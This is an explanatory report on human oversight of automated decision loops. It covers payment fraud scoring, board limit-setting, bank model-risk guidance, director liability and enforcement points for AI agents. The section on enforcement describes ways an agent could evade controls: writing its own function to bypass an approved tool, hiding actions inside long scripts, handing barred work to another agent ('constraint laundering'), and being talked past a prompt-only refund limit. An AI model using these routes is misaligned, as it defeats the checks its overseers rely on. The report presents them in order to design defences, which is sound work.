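# Embedding human oversight and legal constraints inside automated decision loops

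## Automated decision loops and the limits of human speed

An automated decision loop is a repeating cycle in which a system takes in data, decides, acts and takes in the result. Card networks, stock exchanges, lenders and makers of driverless cars run such loops. People still answer for the results, usually through a board, risk committee or similar group that meets periodically. The loop may complete a cycle in milliseconds while the group meets a few times a year, so its members see almost none of the decisions they answer for. Embedding oversight and legal constraints in the loop means writing limits into the software that makes each decision, and bringing in people for cases the software should not settle alone.

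An imaginary payment firm, used throughout this report with illustrative figures, decides 1 million card authorisations a day, or about 12 a second. If a person needs 4 minutes to read one case properly, reading all of them would take about 66,700 hours every day. At 7 productive hours per reviewer, the firm would need about 9,500 reviewers working each day, including weekends. The firm's volume is small for the industry. Taneja (2025) reports in *The heart of Visa* that Visa's network handles up to 83,000 transaction messages a second.

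Besides the wage bill, reviewers would struggle to stay alert because fraud is so rare. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payment company's fraud system, puts it at about 1 payment in 1,000. At that rate the 9,500 reviewers would be looking for about 1,000 frauds a day, and each one found would take about 67 hours of reading. A reviewer could easily go a week without seeing one. Automation bias (the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking) could add to the problem.

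### One payment through the pipeline

A customer who clicks "purchase" starts a decision pipeline, the sequence of software steps that turns one input into one executed decision. The software first gathers data on the amount, the card, the shop and the time of day. Stripe's system assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment, including how many cards people have previously used from the same internet address. The company says it reaches a decision in under 100 milliseconds. The time between a request and its response is called latency, and every check the firm wants to add must fit within the latency its customers will tolerate.

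A statistical model then turns the data into a score. Visa's scores run from 1 to 99, with 99 the riskiest. According to PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud*, Visa sends the score to the cardholder's bank, which decides whether to approve or reject the payment.

Rules come next, and each contains a predicate, a test that returns true or false for a proposed action and its circumstances. "Score above 80" and "amount over 500 euros and card first seen today" are predicates (both invented for the example firm). With Stripe, a business can write rules that allow a payment, block it, send it to review or request 3DS authentication, an extra identity check on the cardholder. Some rules carry a hard constraint, a limit that no action may break, whatever the benefit. For example, the firm must not pay someone on a sanctions list. A soft constraint is a limit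 that may be exceeded at a stated penalty or after a warning, such as a shop's usual daily turnover. An enforcement point is the place in the pipeline where software checks a constraint and can change what happens. Its designers also have to choose whether a check that cannot finish, for instance because a database is down, blocks the payment (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open).

The pipeline then approves, declines or escalates (hands the decision to a person), and finally writes a record. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows a sample record with a risk score of 68, a risk level of "elevated" and an entry for manual review. In the same record, the network approved the payment. The payment has therefore already gone ahead when a person opens the case, and the reviewer can only decide whether to undo it. Undoing it only helps within the reversibility window, the time during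 which an action can still be prevented or undone at acceptable cost. The window for a pair of shoes stays open until the parcel leaves the warehouse, while the window for a game code sent by email has probably closed before the review starts.

The cycle closes when results come back as training data for the next model, for example when a cardholder disputes a charge. This step has also become faster. Stripe's engineers cut their model's training time to under two hours, so experiments that used to run late into the night can now run several times in a working day. A committee that approved a fraud model in January could well be responsible for a different model by March.

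### From microseconds to quarters

Payments fall somewhere in the middle of the range, and stock exchanges are at the fast end, where trading firms race to act on the same public information. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, used exchange message data that include failed attempts, which show the losers of each race as well as the winners. The most common race lasts 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance*, which credits slides from March 2025, gives about 2.8 millionths of a second as the fastest reaction on T7, the trading system of the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse. A person waiting to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second to react, which is enough time for 25,000 consecutive races lasting 10 millionths of a second each.

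Vehicle control is almost slow enough for a person to take part, which arguably makes it treacherous. At 108 kilometres an hour a car covers 30 metres a second, so it travels 7.5 metres if the person takes a quarter of a second to reach the brake. A passenger who was reading will take longer to react. Software can also score a loan application quickly, but little is lost if the answer comes the next day, since the money has not moved. The lender chooses the speed for commercial reasons and can choose a slower one for difficult cases.

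AI agents, programs built on a language model that act through software tools such as email or a code editor, are slow by these standards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed the turns of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from when it starts working to when it stops. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A turn can contain many actions, though, and the user may be away for all of them.

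The people in charge also meet infrequently. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), the risk committee of a US bank holding company with $100 billion or more in assets must meet at least quarterly. The eCFR, the US government's online text of its regulations, lists the same minimum for the US risk committees of foreign banks. In the annual survey of S&P 500 boards by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2025), boards averaged 7.1 meetings a year, down from 8.1 a decade earlier, and about a third met five times or fewer. Audit committees averaged 8.1 meetings.

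The table sets these durations against the number of decisions that the example firm makes in the same time.

| What happens | How long it takes | Decisions by the example firm meanwhile | Source of the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common trading race | 5–10 millionths of a second | 0 | *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* |
| Fraud decision on one payment | under 0.1 second | about 1 | Stripe |
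| Human reaction to an expected signal | about 0.25 second | 3 | round working figure |
| Median turn of a coding agent | about 45 seconds | 520 | Anthropic |
| Human review of one case | 4 minutes | 2,800 | illustrative assumption |
| Longest 1 in 1,000 agent turns | over 45 minutes | 31,000 | Anthropic |
| Gap between average board meetings | 51 days | 51 million | Spencer Stuart (arithmetic) |
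| Longest usual gap for a large US bank's risk committee | about 91 days | 91 million | Federal Reserve |

Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes between quarterly meetings. Stripe reports that its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, which is a good rate. At that rate, the example firm would refuse roughly 91,000 legitimate payments from one meeting to the next.

### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

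A human in the loop approves each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches the system work and can intervene. A human over the loop sets the limits beforehand and may never see any of the system's decisions.

Usage varies, so it helps to check how each document defines its terms. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms for a supervisory role with the ability to take control when something goes wrong. DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* separates them and reserves "over" for governance and oversight of the whole system. The distinction matters for periodic bodies because a committee that meets every quarter cannot take control when something goes wrong between meetings. Describing it as supervising the loop suggests a safeguard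 that does not exist.

People change how they oversee a system as they get used to it. Claude Code by default requires its user to approve every action, which puts the user in the loop. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of supervision than they seem. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons mostly concern getting the task done. The data also do not show whether users were watching during the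 roughly nine in ten turns they did not interrupt.

Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked on payment and messaging systems, argues in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* (Communications of the ACM) that oversight has to run at machine speed. He describes fraud systems that flag threats in milliseconds and then wait days for compliance approval, and routing decisions that change by the second but are audited quarterly. A reader objected that the governor must be separate from the governed, and compared the proposal to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replied that people would write the rules, software would only apply them, and high-stakes cases would go to a person. This reply gives up most of the self-governance in the title, but the remaining proposal, a human over the loop plus escalation, is much easier to defend. The mismatch in speed he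 describes is real, but his evidence is thin. He says his systems have handled billions in value more reliably than manual review, without giving data.

Singapore's newer framework for AI agents combines the positions in a similar way. Organisations should limit an agent's powers and keep people accountable at critical points, according to Human Resources Online's summary, *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

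### Speed, volume and irreversibility

The obstacles to human review are separate problems, even if "too fast" seems to cover them all, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Trading races are a clear example of decisions that are fast but not very numerous. For a stock in the FTSE 100, the index of large London-listed companies, a race happens about once a minute. One person could keep count of the races, but each is too fast for anyone to decide, so hiring more people would not help. The remedy is to build the limit into the software before the race starts, or to slow the loop down where its owners have the power to do that.

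Volume is the opposite problem, because each decision could wait for a person but there are too many to review. More staff would help in principle, but the practical remedies are to send people a selected few cases, check samples, and limit totals. PDPC reports that the ride-hailing company Grab makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and leaves people out of them because reviewing so many is not feasible and a poor allocation does little or no harm. Only the second reason justifies the choice. A company making as many decisions as Grab, each as serious as a hospital's, would also be unable to review them all, but it would still need some other protection.

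Oversight can fail even when a system is slow and makes few decisions, if its actions can't be undone. Nobody can take back a wrong email that an agent has sent to a customer. The remedy is to pause or require approval before the action, or to change the action so that it can be reversed for longer, such as by holding a transfer for an hour. These steps may be less burdensome than they sound, since Anthropic classed only 0.8% of a sample of nearly 1 million agent actions as irreversible. However, Claude itself did the classifying, and about half the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy, so the share could be a good deal higher elsewhere.

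The same distinction explains the limits of a kill switch, which halts a system's actions at once, and of a fallback, the simpler or safer behaviour that takes over when the main system is stopped or overruled. Both affect only future decisions. If a faulty rule goes live at the example firm and staff take ten minutes to notice and stop it, almost 7,000 payments will already have gone through the pipeline.

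### Legal, safety and financial limits

Constraints also differ in who sets them and what happens after a breach. Legislators and regulators write the legal ones, and a company's board cannot relax them, even when an exception would be profitable. Legal constraints also vary between countries. Chandel's messaging platform served 47 markets, each with its own compliance constraints. A breach can bring fines, lawsuits or the loss of a licence. According to PDPC, Suade Labs, whose software prepares regulatory reports for banks, keeps a human in the loop for those reports because a wrong recommendation could leave its clients with a significant cost for non-compliance. Suade is less strict about whether the model leans towards false alarms or missed cases, where clients have different preferences and can adjust the setting.

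Safety constraints are based on the physical harm a machine can do to people. Engineers derive them from tests and models of the machine, often under standards that a regulator enforces. A breach can injure or kill people. For safety-critical systems, PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control or, where that is impossible, that the system be able to shut down safely.

A body that meets periodically has more say over financial constraints than over any other kind. They express its risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it has agreed to accept, and a breach costs money, first of all the firm's own. The division of labour in the Federal Reserve rule is fairly typical of large banks. The risk committee approves the risk-management policies, and the chief risk officer oversees how limits are set and compliance is monitored across the enterprise. The law requires a limit on liquidity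 risk, which is roughly the risk that the bank can't pay what it owes when it falls due, but leaves the level to the full board, which must approve it at least once a year.

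## How boards and committees set limits for decisions they will not see

When a board approves a fraud-loss limit in January, it affects how the firm handles every payment until the board next meets. Several people, most of whom were not at the January meeting, have to translate what the directors wanted into a setting the payment software can apply, and the meaning can shift at each step.

### From risk appetite to released code

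The example firm's board begins with its risk appetite. The directors accept some fraud, because a firm that tolerated none would turn away many honest customers, but they want losses to stay small relative to the firm's fee income. Engineers cannot program this limit because "small" is too vague.

In an illustrative case, the risk committee limits fraud losses to €2.73 million in a 91-day quarter, or €30,000 a day. A fraud that gets through costs the firm €80 on average, so the firm can miss at most 375 a day. With about 1,000 attempts a day, it has to catch at least 625.

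The fraud team then looks for a setting in the code that will meet the board's limit. It replays past payments through the model to see what would have happened at different cut-offs. If the software declines every payment with a risk score above 80, it misses 300 frauds a day, which cost €24,000, and refuses about 1,000 legitimate payments. At a cut-off of 85, it misses 375 frauds and the losses use up the whole limit. The team chooses 80, which leaves €6,000 a day unused. The board's limit is now expressed as the number 80 in a configuration file, where a new engineer might well take it for an arbitrary setting.

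The number is also right only while its assumptions hold. If thieves move on to more expensive goods and the average loss rises to €110, the same 300 misses cost €33,000 a day, which puts the firm over its limit even though nobody has changed the software. The team should record the assumed fraud rate and average loss next to the cut-off, and someone has to keep comparing them with the actual figures.

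At the example firm, this job falls to the head of fraud risk, the limit's named owner. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure* (2026), a sponsored article about a roundtable that Risk.net held with Cisco, reports participants' complaint that a single owner is often one of the people least able to control the outcome. Sponsored articles deserve some suspicion, but the complaint is believable. If the head of fraud risk can't block a release or overrule the data team, the committee will blame them for outcomes they couldn't control.

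The chain ends with an approved release. One engineer writes the change, someone else approves it, and the release record includes the limit behind the new setting and the meeting where the committee agreed to it. An auditor can then trace the software running today back to the committee's decision. Without the record, the firm might still be within its limit, but nobody could show that the software was applying the limit.

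### What it costs to wait for a meeting

Suppose a gang finds a kind of payment that the model scores as safe, and 1% of the firm's million daily decisions now wrongly approve a payment that loses €80. That makes 10,000 bad approvals a day, ten times the total number of frauds, caught or missed, that the firm normally faces. The firm loses €800,000 a day, or about €33,000 an hour. At that rate, it would reach the quarter's limit in less than three and a half days and lose about €73 million over a full 91-day quarter.

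A firm would call an emergency meeting rather than wait out the quarter. If the committee takes two days to convene, the firm loses €1.6 million in the meantime, more than half its limit for the quarter. A duty manager with the power to act in the first hour would keep the loss to about €33,000.

All this assumes that somebody notices the fraud. Cardholders can take weeks to dispute a charge, so reported fraud losses are a poor alarm. The firm needs an earlier sign, such as a jump in approvals at one type of shop, and a threshold at which the duty manager acts without waiting for proof. Some of these alarms will be false, and the committee should accept that in advance so that the duty manager doesn't learn to hesitate.

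### Who may change a limit

It makes sense to require more authority to loosen a limit than to tighten it. At the example firm, only the risk committee can raise the quarterly loss limit, and only within the board's risk appetite. Raising the fraud cut-off lets more payments through, so the head of fraud risk needs a second signature from compliance to do it, but the duty manager can lower it alone at any hour.

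ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading, risk management and compliance staff should set the limits on trading orders together, and that risk and compliance should take part in any revision. A trader should not be able to override a hard limit, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of its parameters first. This keeps the decision away from the trader, who most wants the order to go through.

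Emergency authority between meetings needs its own limits, because tightening does harm too. If the duty manager drops the cut-off from 80 to 60, the firm might refuse 20,000 honest customers a day. The example firm therefore lets an emergency setting stand for 72 hours and requires a report to the committee's chair the same day. If the chair hasn't made a decision by the end of that period, it is safer to keep the emergency setting and sound an alarm until the chair does. Restoring the old setting automatically would expose the firm again if the gang were still active.

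Some events should prompt the committee to review a limit before its next scheduled meeting. ESMA expects trading firms to retest their controls after an incident that suggests the controls may not be working as designed, and after a major change in market conditions that could make them ineffective. It also expects firms to count how often each control triggers. The payment firm could sensibly set a review for when the average fraud loss reaches €100, since 300 misses a day would then use up the entire limit. A control that hasn't triggered for a year is also worth checking, in case someone has disconnected it.

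### Material changes, and small ones that add up

Committees also have to decide which software changes count as changes to what they approved. ESMA calls a change material if it may alter a trading algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Firms must timestamp, approve and record every material change, then retest the algorithm. The briefing is not binding, but it contains a usable list of what to look for, which the right-hand column below applies to the payment firm.

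| Type of change | ESMA's examples | Equivalent at the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | A new rule for cards on first use |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, slicing, routing | An identity check where the software used to decline |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | The card model applied to bank transfers |
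| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill switch logic, alert triggers | A different cut-off |
| External dependencies | New data feeds or outside providers, changes to trading systems | A new supplier of address data |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | The fraud model's monthly retraining |

The list is deliberately incomplete. ESMA also warns that a series of minor recalibrations, each too small to appear on such a list, can add up to a material change in the model's output that nobody has tested.

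This could happen at the payment firm if shops complained about refused customers and the fraud team responded by raising the cut-off by one point a week. Each point would let through another 15 frauds a day, costing €1,200, or 4% of the limit. If the firm's policy required approval only for changes worth more than 5% of the limit, the team would never have to ask. Losses would reach the limit after five weeks and rise to €31,200 a day in the sixth. By the end of a 13-week quarter, the cut-off would be 93 and the daily loss €39,600, almost a third over the limit, without any breach of the approval policy. The firm could prevent this by measuring each change against the version the committee last approved instead of last week's version. The second one-point rise would then count as 8% and go to the committee.

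### Approving a range of changes in advance

If every retraining needs approval, a committee that meets quarterly will either delay improvements or start approving them without proper review. US medical-device law offers a way to avoid this. The maker of software that reads scans or heart rhythms normally has to return to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device.

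In its final guidance on AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, the FDA asks for modification plans to include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised a plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. For example, a company could plan to retrain its stroke-detection software on scans from new brands of scanner, provided each new version finds at least as many strokes in an agreed test. The company couldn't use that plan to make the software detect tumours, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

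Similarly, the payment firm's committee could approve any cut-off between 70 and 85, and any retrained model that, on an agreed set of test data, would miss no more than 375 frauds a day and refuse no more than 1,500 legitimate payments. The head of fraud risk could release anything within those limits, and anything else would need the committee's approval. The fixed ceiling also stops small weekly increases from taking the cut-off above 85.

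The committee is now approving a test more than a model, so the arrangement fails if the test is poor. Fraud changes quickly, and a model can do very well on last year's payments but miss the methods used this month. The plan therefore needs an expiry date and a rule for refreshing the test data. This is less of a problem for medical devices, because conditions such as stroke don't adapt to avoid detection.

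### US guidance on model risk

US bank regulators have recently become less specific about what boards should do. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on model risk since 2011. Model risk is roughly the chance of losing money through decisions that rely on a model's output. The replacement is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

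*Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes how much the agencies removed from their earlier guidance, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for the board or its delegates to approve the bank's model-risk policies and review them annually, and for the bank to review each model at least once a year. The agencies have dropped both intervals and now recommend clear roles and accountability in general terms. How closely a bank examines a model should depend on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with the weight of its output in business decisions. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

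Losing the annual review matters less for a model that retrains every month, since a yearly review would examine only one version in twelve. But a bank that drops the yearly date has to replace it with something better, and the new guidance gives directors little help in judging whether it has done so. Validation, the check that a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner. In that case they recommend telling the people affected about the model's limitations and adding controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A bank under attack from a fraud gang could reasonably rely on this exception.

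The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks whose models are unusually widespread or complex. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. At a bank, a fraud score like the example firm's would count as a model. The rule that declines every payment scoring above 80 might not count on its own, but moving that cut-off directly changes the loss, so it would be unwise to govern the score and the rule separately.

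SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but covers other kinds of AI. The agencies told banks to govern the excluded systems through their general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI. By October, the agencies were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they could shut them down, according to unnamed sources in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by the Khaleej Times.

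In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its own examiners. The title is the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC judges risk by the consequences of a system's actions, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight, and gives technical sophistication little weight. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This seems a better starting point than SR 26-2's definition, under which the simple agent might not count as a model.

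The OCC's supervisory framework for AI creates no new requirements, and banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI under it. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists matters that examiners may look into, including who sets the risk appetite, who is accountable for each use and what reaches the board. Another firm's account, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), highlights the OCC's recognition that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter its behaviour. ESMA has a similar concern about recalibration, but here the bank may not have made the change itself.

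### What Delaware law asks of directors

Regulators address their guidance to firms, but directors themselves also owe duties to the company. According to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the board's responsibilities include overseeing legal compliance and the authority it has delegated to management. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have worked out what this oversight requires.

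The leading case is *In re Caremark* (1996), in which shareholders accused a healthcare company's directors of failing to prevent illegal payments to doctors. The Court of Chancery approved a settlement and explained that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings them information about legal compliance. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up any such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

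For a long time, almost any board seemed able to meet this duty, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no process requiring managers to report on it, so warnings that reached management never reached the directors. The company replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. Ruling on the allegations before any trial, the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because neither the compliance nor the briefings amounted to an effort by the board itself to monitor the most important risk in the business.

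Directors don't have to read individual decisions, prevent every violation or choose the best controls. A board that makes a real effort is not liable just because the effort fails. Shareholders who sue have to show bad faith, and most don't succeed. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ordinary business losses as failures of oversight. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that directors should have seen the bank's subprime mortgage losses coming.

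If the payment firm were a Delaware company, a €73 million fraud loss might therefore expose its directors to less legal risk than a cheaper failure in its sanctions checks. The fraud limit is a commercial choice, while the sanctions checks implement the law. Even well-engineered checks might not protect the directors. If reports about the checks went no further than management, the directors' position would resemble the one alleged at Blue Bell.

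### Approved on paper, changed in use

Even when every step from risk appetite to release is complete, a board can end up answering for a use it did not review. Erpenbach (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI*, argues that a system can keep its approval, its documents and its place on the risk register while its practical role changes. A tool adopted to support decisions can in effect start making them, because staff defer to it and sign off as a formality. Staff may also start using a document summariser to rank or screen documents, which carries different legal risks.

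Erpenbach would keep the existing controls and add what she calls functional continuity review. The board would periodically check that the system still feeds into the decision the directors had in mind when they approved it, and that the risk and duty attached to it have not changed. Updates, changes of provider and new connections to other software could reopen the approval. At each review, the directors would ask what the system now does and who relies on it, and record whether its role is still the one they approved.

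She offers scenarios but no documented cases, so her post can't show how common the problem is. Regulators seem to share the concern. SR 26-2 recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, and Greenberg Traurig lists "scope drift" among the subjects of the OCC's framework. ESMA's list partly overlaps with these, since it includes changes of scope and of outside providers.

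Most of these triggers work only if somebody makes a visible change. Suppose the payment firm's lending team starts using the fraud score to decide who may pay in instalments. The fraud model, its cut-off and its release record stay the same, but the score now affects access to credit, which brings in different laws and a different kind of harm. The fraud committee would see nothing unusual in its loss figures. A simple monthly check of the programs requesting the score against the committee's approved list would catch this.

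Growing deference is harder to catch, because it adds no new program to the list. The best sign may be how often staff overturn the system's recommendations. If that rate falls from 12% to 1% in a year, the model may have improved, or people may have stopped checking it. To find out which, the firm could give experienced reviewers a sample of the same cases with the recommendations hidden and see how often they disagree with the system.

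## Where in a decision pipeline a constraint can be enforced

Once engineers have released the committee's limit, software has to apply it, and where that software sits in the pipeline determines whether it can prevent a breach or only report one. Computer security has long used a model called the reference monitor for this job. The monitor stands between a program and a protected resource, such as a file, and allows or refuses requests. Every access goes through it, nobody can bypass it or tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. *SARC*, a proposal for governing AI agents, takes the idea from the computer scientists Anderson and Lampson (Besanson, 2026).

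The example firm's sanctions check could fall short in all these ways. An overnight job that retries declined payments might call the card network directly and never reach the check. An analyst might turn the check off for a test and forget to turn it back on. And if the firm relied on its fraud model to refuse people on the sanctions list, nobody could confirm from the model's parameters that it always refuses them. A short program that compares a name with a list is much easier to verify, which is a good reason to keep the check separate from the model.

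AI agents make it harder to ensure that every action goes through the check. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that an agent able to run code could write its own function for sending email and bypass the approved tool. If an agent runs a long script as a single step, a check on individual steps will miss what happens inside it. Besanson describes another gap, "constraint laundering", in which an agent barred from an action hands the work to an agent without the same ban. He proposes that the second agent inherit the first one's constraints and use only the permissions that every member of the chain holds.

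### Before, during and after an action

SARC stands for state, action space, reward and constraints. The first three come from reinforcement learning, a way of training software through rewards. Besanson adds constraints as a separate part of the specification so that designers don't build them into the reward. Each constraint needs a source (such as a law or contract), a class, a predicate, a threshold at which the predicate fires, a response when it fires, and a place where the software checks the constraint.

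The software checks constraints at four enforcement points. One of these, the pre-action gate, tests an action before it starts. It suits hard constraints such as the ban on paying people on a sanctions list, because refusing a payment is only useful before the money moves. The fraud cut-off of 80 also belongs at this gate.

An action-time monitor runs during an action and can interrupt it. It is of little use during a card authorisation, which takes a fraction of a second. But if the firm paid 10,000 shops in one batch over several minutes, a monitor could keep a running total and halt the batch if the total became implausible. Besanson uses this enforcement point for soft constraints that depend on partial results, and for hard constraints when the action unfolds gradually.

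A post-action auditor compares the situation before and after an action. It can delay or block the next action, but it can't prevent the one that has just finished. This works for a soft constraint such as a shop's usual daily turnover, where one payment above that level does little harm and the firm mainly wants to slow down later ones.

The escalation router sends flagged actions to a person, records the decision and returns control to the software. The gate can call the router when a proposed action is already suspicious, and the auditor can call it when the result is suspicious. If nobody answers within a set time, the software refuses the action. If the reviewer changes the action, the new version goes back through the gate, so a person can't accidentally approve something that a hard constraint forbids.

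The classes overlap more than this suggests. Besanson treats approval for purchases over €50,000 as a hard constraint in his simulation and as an escalation constraint in his sample specification. Both are reasonable, because "no large order without approval" is a prohibition that a person can satisfy by approving the order. The constraint's place in the pipeline is the same either way, because the software tests it before placing the order.

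### Prompt, code, tool or outside layer

Designers also have to decide which part of the system contains the check. Suppose the payment firm uses an AI agent to handle complaints and wants to stop it refunding more than €200 at a time. The firm could put the limit in any of four layers, shown in Besanson's order from weakest to strongest. The refund examples are illustrative.

| Layer | How it applies the €200 limit | How the limit could fail |
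|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The agent's instructions include the limit | The model ignores the instruction, or a customer's message talks it round |
| Orchestrating code | The program that passes the model's requests to its tools checks the amount | The agent reaches the refund system by a route that skips this program |
| Tool | The refund function rejects larger amounts | The agent uses a different tool, such as one that issues vouchers |
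| Outside policy layer | A payment gateway run by another team rejects larger amounts | Someone misconfigures the gateway or gives the agent broader credentials |

A prompt makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one, so neither Besanson nor Kaptein and colleagues would rely on it for a hard constraint. It is still worth including because an agent told about the limit will propose fewer refunds that the software has to block, which saves time and leaves reviewers with fewer cases.

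The ranking measures how hard a layer is to get around, but a layer that ranks high may lack the information some decisions need. The gateway has the amount and the account number, but probably not the conversation in which the customer described a broken kettle. The firm could therefore enforce the €200 ceiling at the gateway and use the orchestrating code, which has the whole conversation, to determine whether the customer deserves a refund.

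An outside layer can intervene during an action as well as refuse it beforehand. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes such a layer for robots and other physical systems, placed between the agent's intended action and the machine's movement. The layer admits or rejects capabilities, evaluates policies, monitors the movement, and can interrupt it or start a recovery. Recovery matters because a robot arm that stops halfway through lifting a load may be more dangerous than one that puts the load down.

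### Why a penalty can't replace a prohibition

It might seem simpler to give the software a heavy penalty for violations and let it work out for itself that they aren't worth it. Besanson argues against this with a small example. The software chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one. The risky action brings a gain G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it violates a hard constraint and incurs a penalty M. Its expected value is

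(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is above 0 whenever ε is less than G/(G + M).

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If the chance of a violation is 0.9%, the risky action is worth 0.91 on average, so software that maximises reward will take it. Over 1,000 such choices, it would violate the constraint about nine times and still gain about 910. Raising the penalty to 1 million lowers the threshold to about 0.001%, but the software would still take actions with a risk below that. Very large penalties also make the reward signal numerically unstable.

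Besanson fixes the penalty first and then chooses a violation rare enough to be worth the risk. If the designer knows the chance of a violation, ε, the same inequality shows that any penalty above G(1 − ε)/ε deters it. That threshold is just over 1,100 for a chance of 0.9% and 9,990 for 0.1%. Besanson therefore claims only that in some settings no finite penalty guarantees compliance. A payment firm is poorly placed to enforce sanctions with penalties, because it seldom knows the chance that a particular customer is on the list under another name, and that chance varies from one customer to the next.

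The mathematical alternative is to count violations separately from the reward and require the expected number to be zero. This rules out the risky action however large the gain. It would also rule out nearly every payment if applied literally, because there is always a tiny chance that the recipient is a listed person hiding their identity. In practice, the firm can only forbid what its predicate detects, such as a name that closely matches one on the list, and it has to decide how close the match must be.

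That decision again requires putting a number on violations. In Besanson's illustration, wrongly blocking a valid action counts as a loss of 1 unit and missing a regulatory violation as a loss of 100. Raising wrongful blocks from 1% to 5% of actions is then worthwhile if it cuts missed violations by more than 0.04 percentage points, before counting the cost of escalations. The designers weigh violations this way only once, when they set the threshold, and a committee can question the figures. The software can't weigh the violation against the profit on each payment. This seems a better reason for prohibitions than the mathematical example, because it applies even when somebody could calculate a large enough penalty.

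### How much time a check may take

Every enforcement point adds latency. Besanson calculates an AI agent's total latency as the time taken by the language model, the tool, and the checks before, during and after the action. A strong model may take tens of seconds, and a tool may take from a fraction of a second to several seconds. A check that makes a simple comparison takes a few milliseconds at most, or tens of milliseconds if it has to retrieve documents. He recommends that a check take no longer than the tool call it governs, which rules out using a second language model as a check.

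A second model would also bring back the unpredictability that the check is supposed to limit. Kaptein and colleagues require that the same inputs always produce the same decision, partly so that an auditor can reproduce it. But some rules, such as "do not mislead the customer", are hard to express as a comparison of amounts or names. Besanson would train a fixed classifier for these. Kaptein and colleagues would add a model's assessment as another step in the agent's work, which a deterministic rule could then take into account. Either way, someone still has to measure how often the classifier or model is wrong.

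The payment firm has much less time than an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that it allows 100 milliseconds for a decision and uses 30 for network travel, 30 for gathering data and 20 for scoring. This leaves 20 milliseconds for all constraint checks combined, so a 50-millisecond search of a remote sanctions database won't fit. The firm can instead screen customers and shops when they sign up and again when the sanctions list changes, and store the result as a yes-or-no flag that the pipeline reads in under a millisecond.

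Kaptein and colleagues divide the checks similarly. Those that depend only on the agent itself, such as whether it has a named owner and whether anyone has changed its definition, run before the task begins. The rest run at every step.

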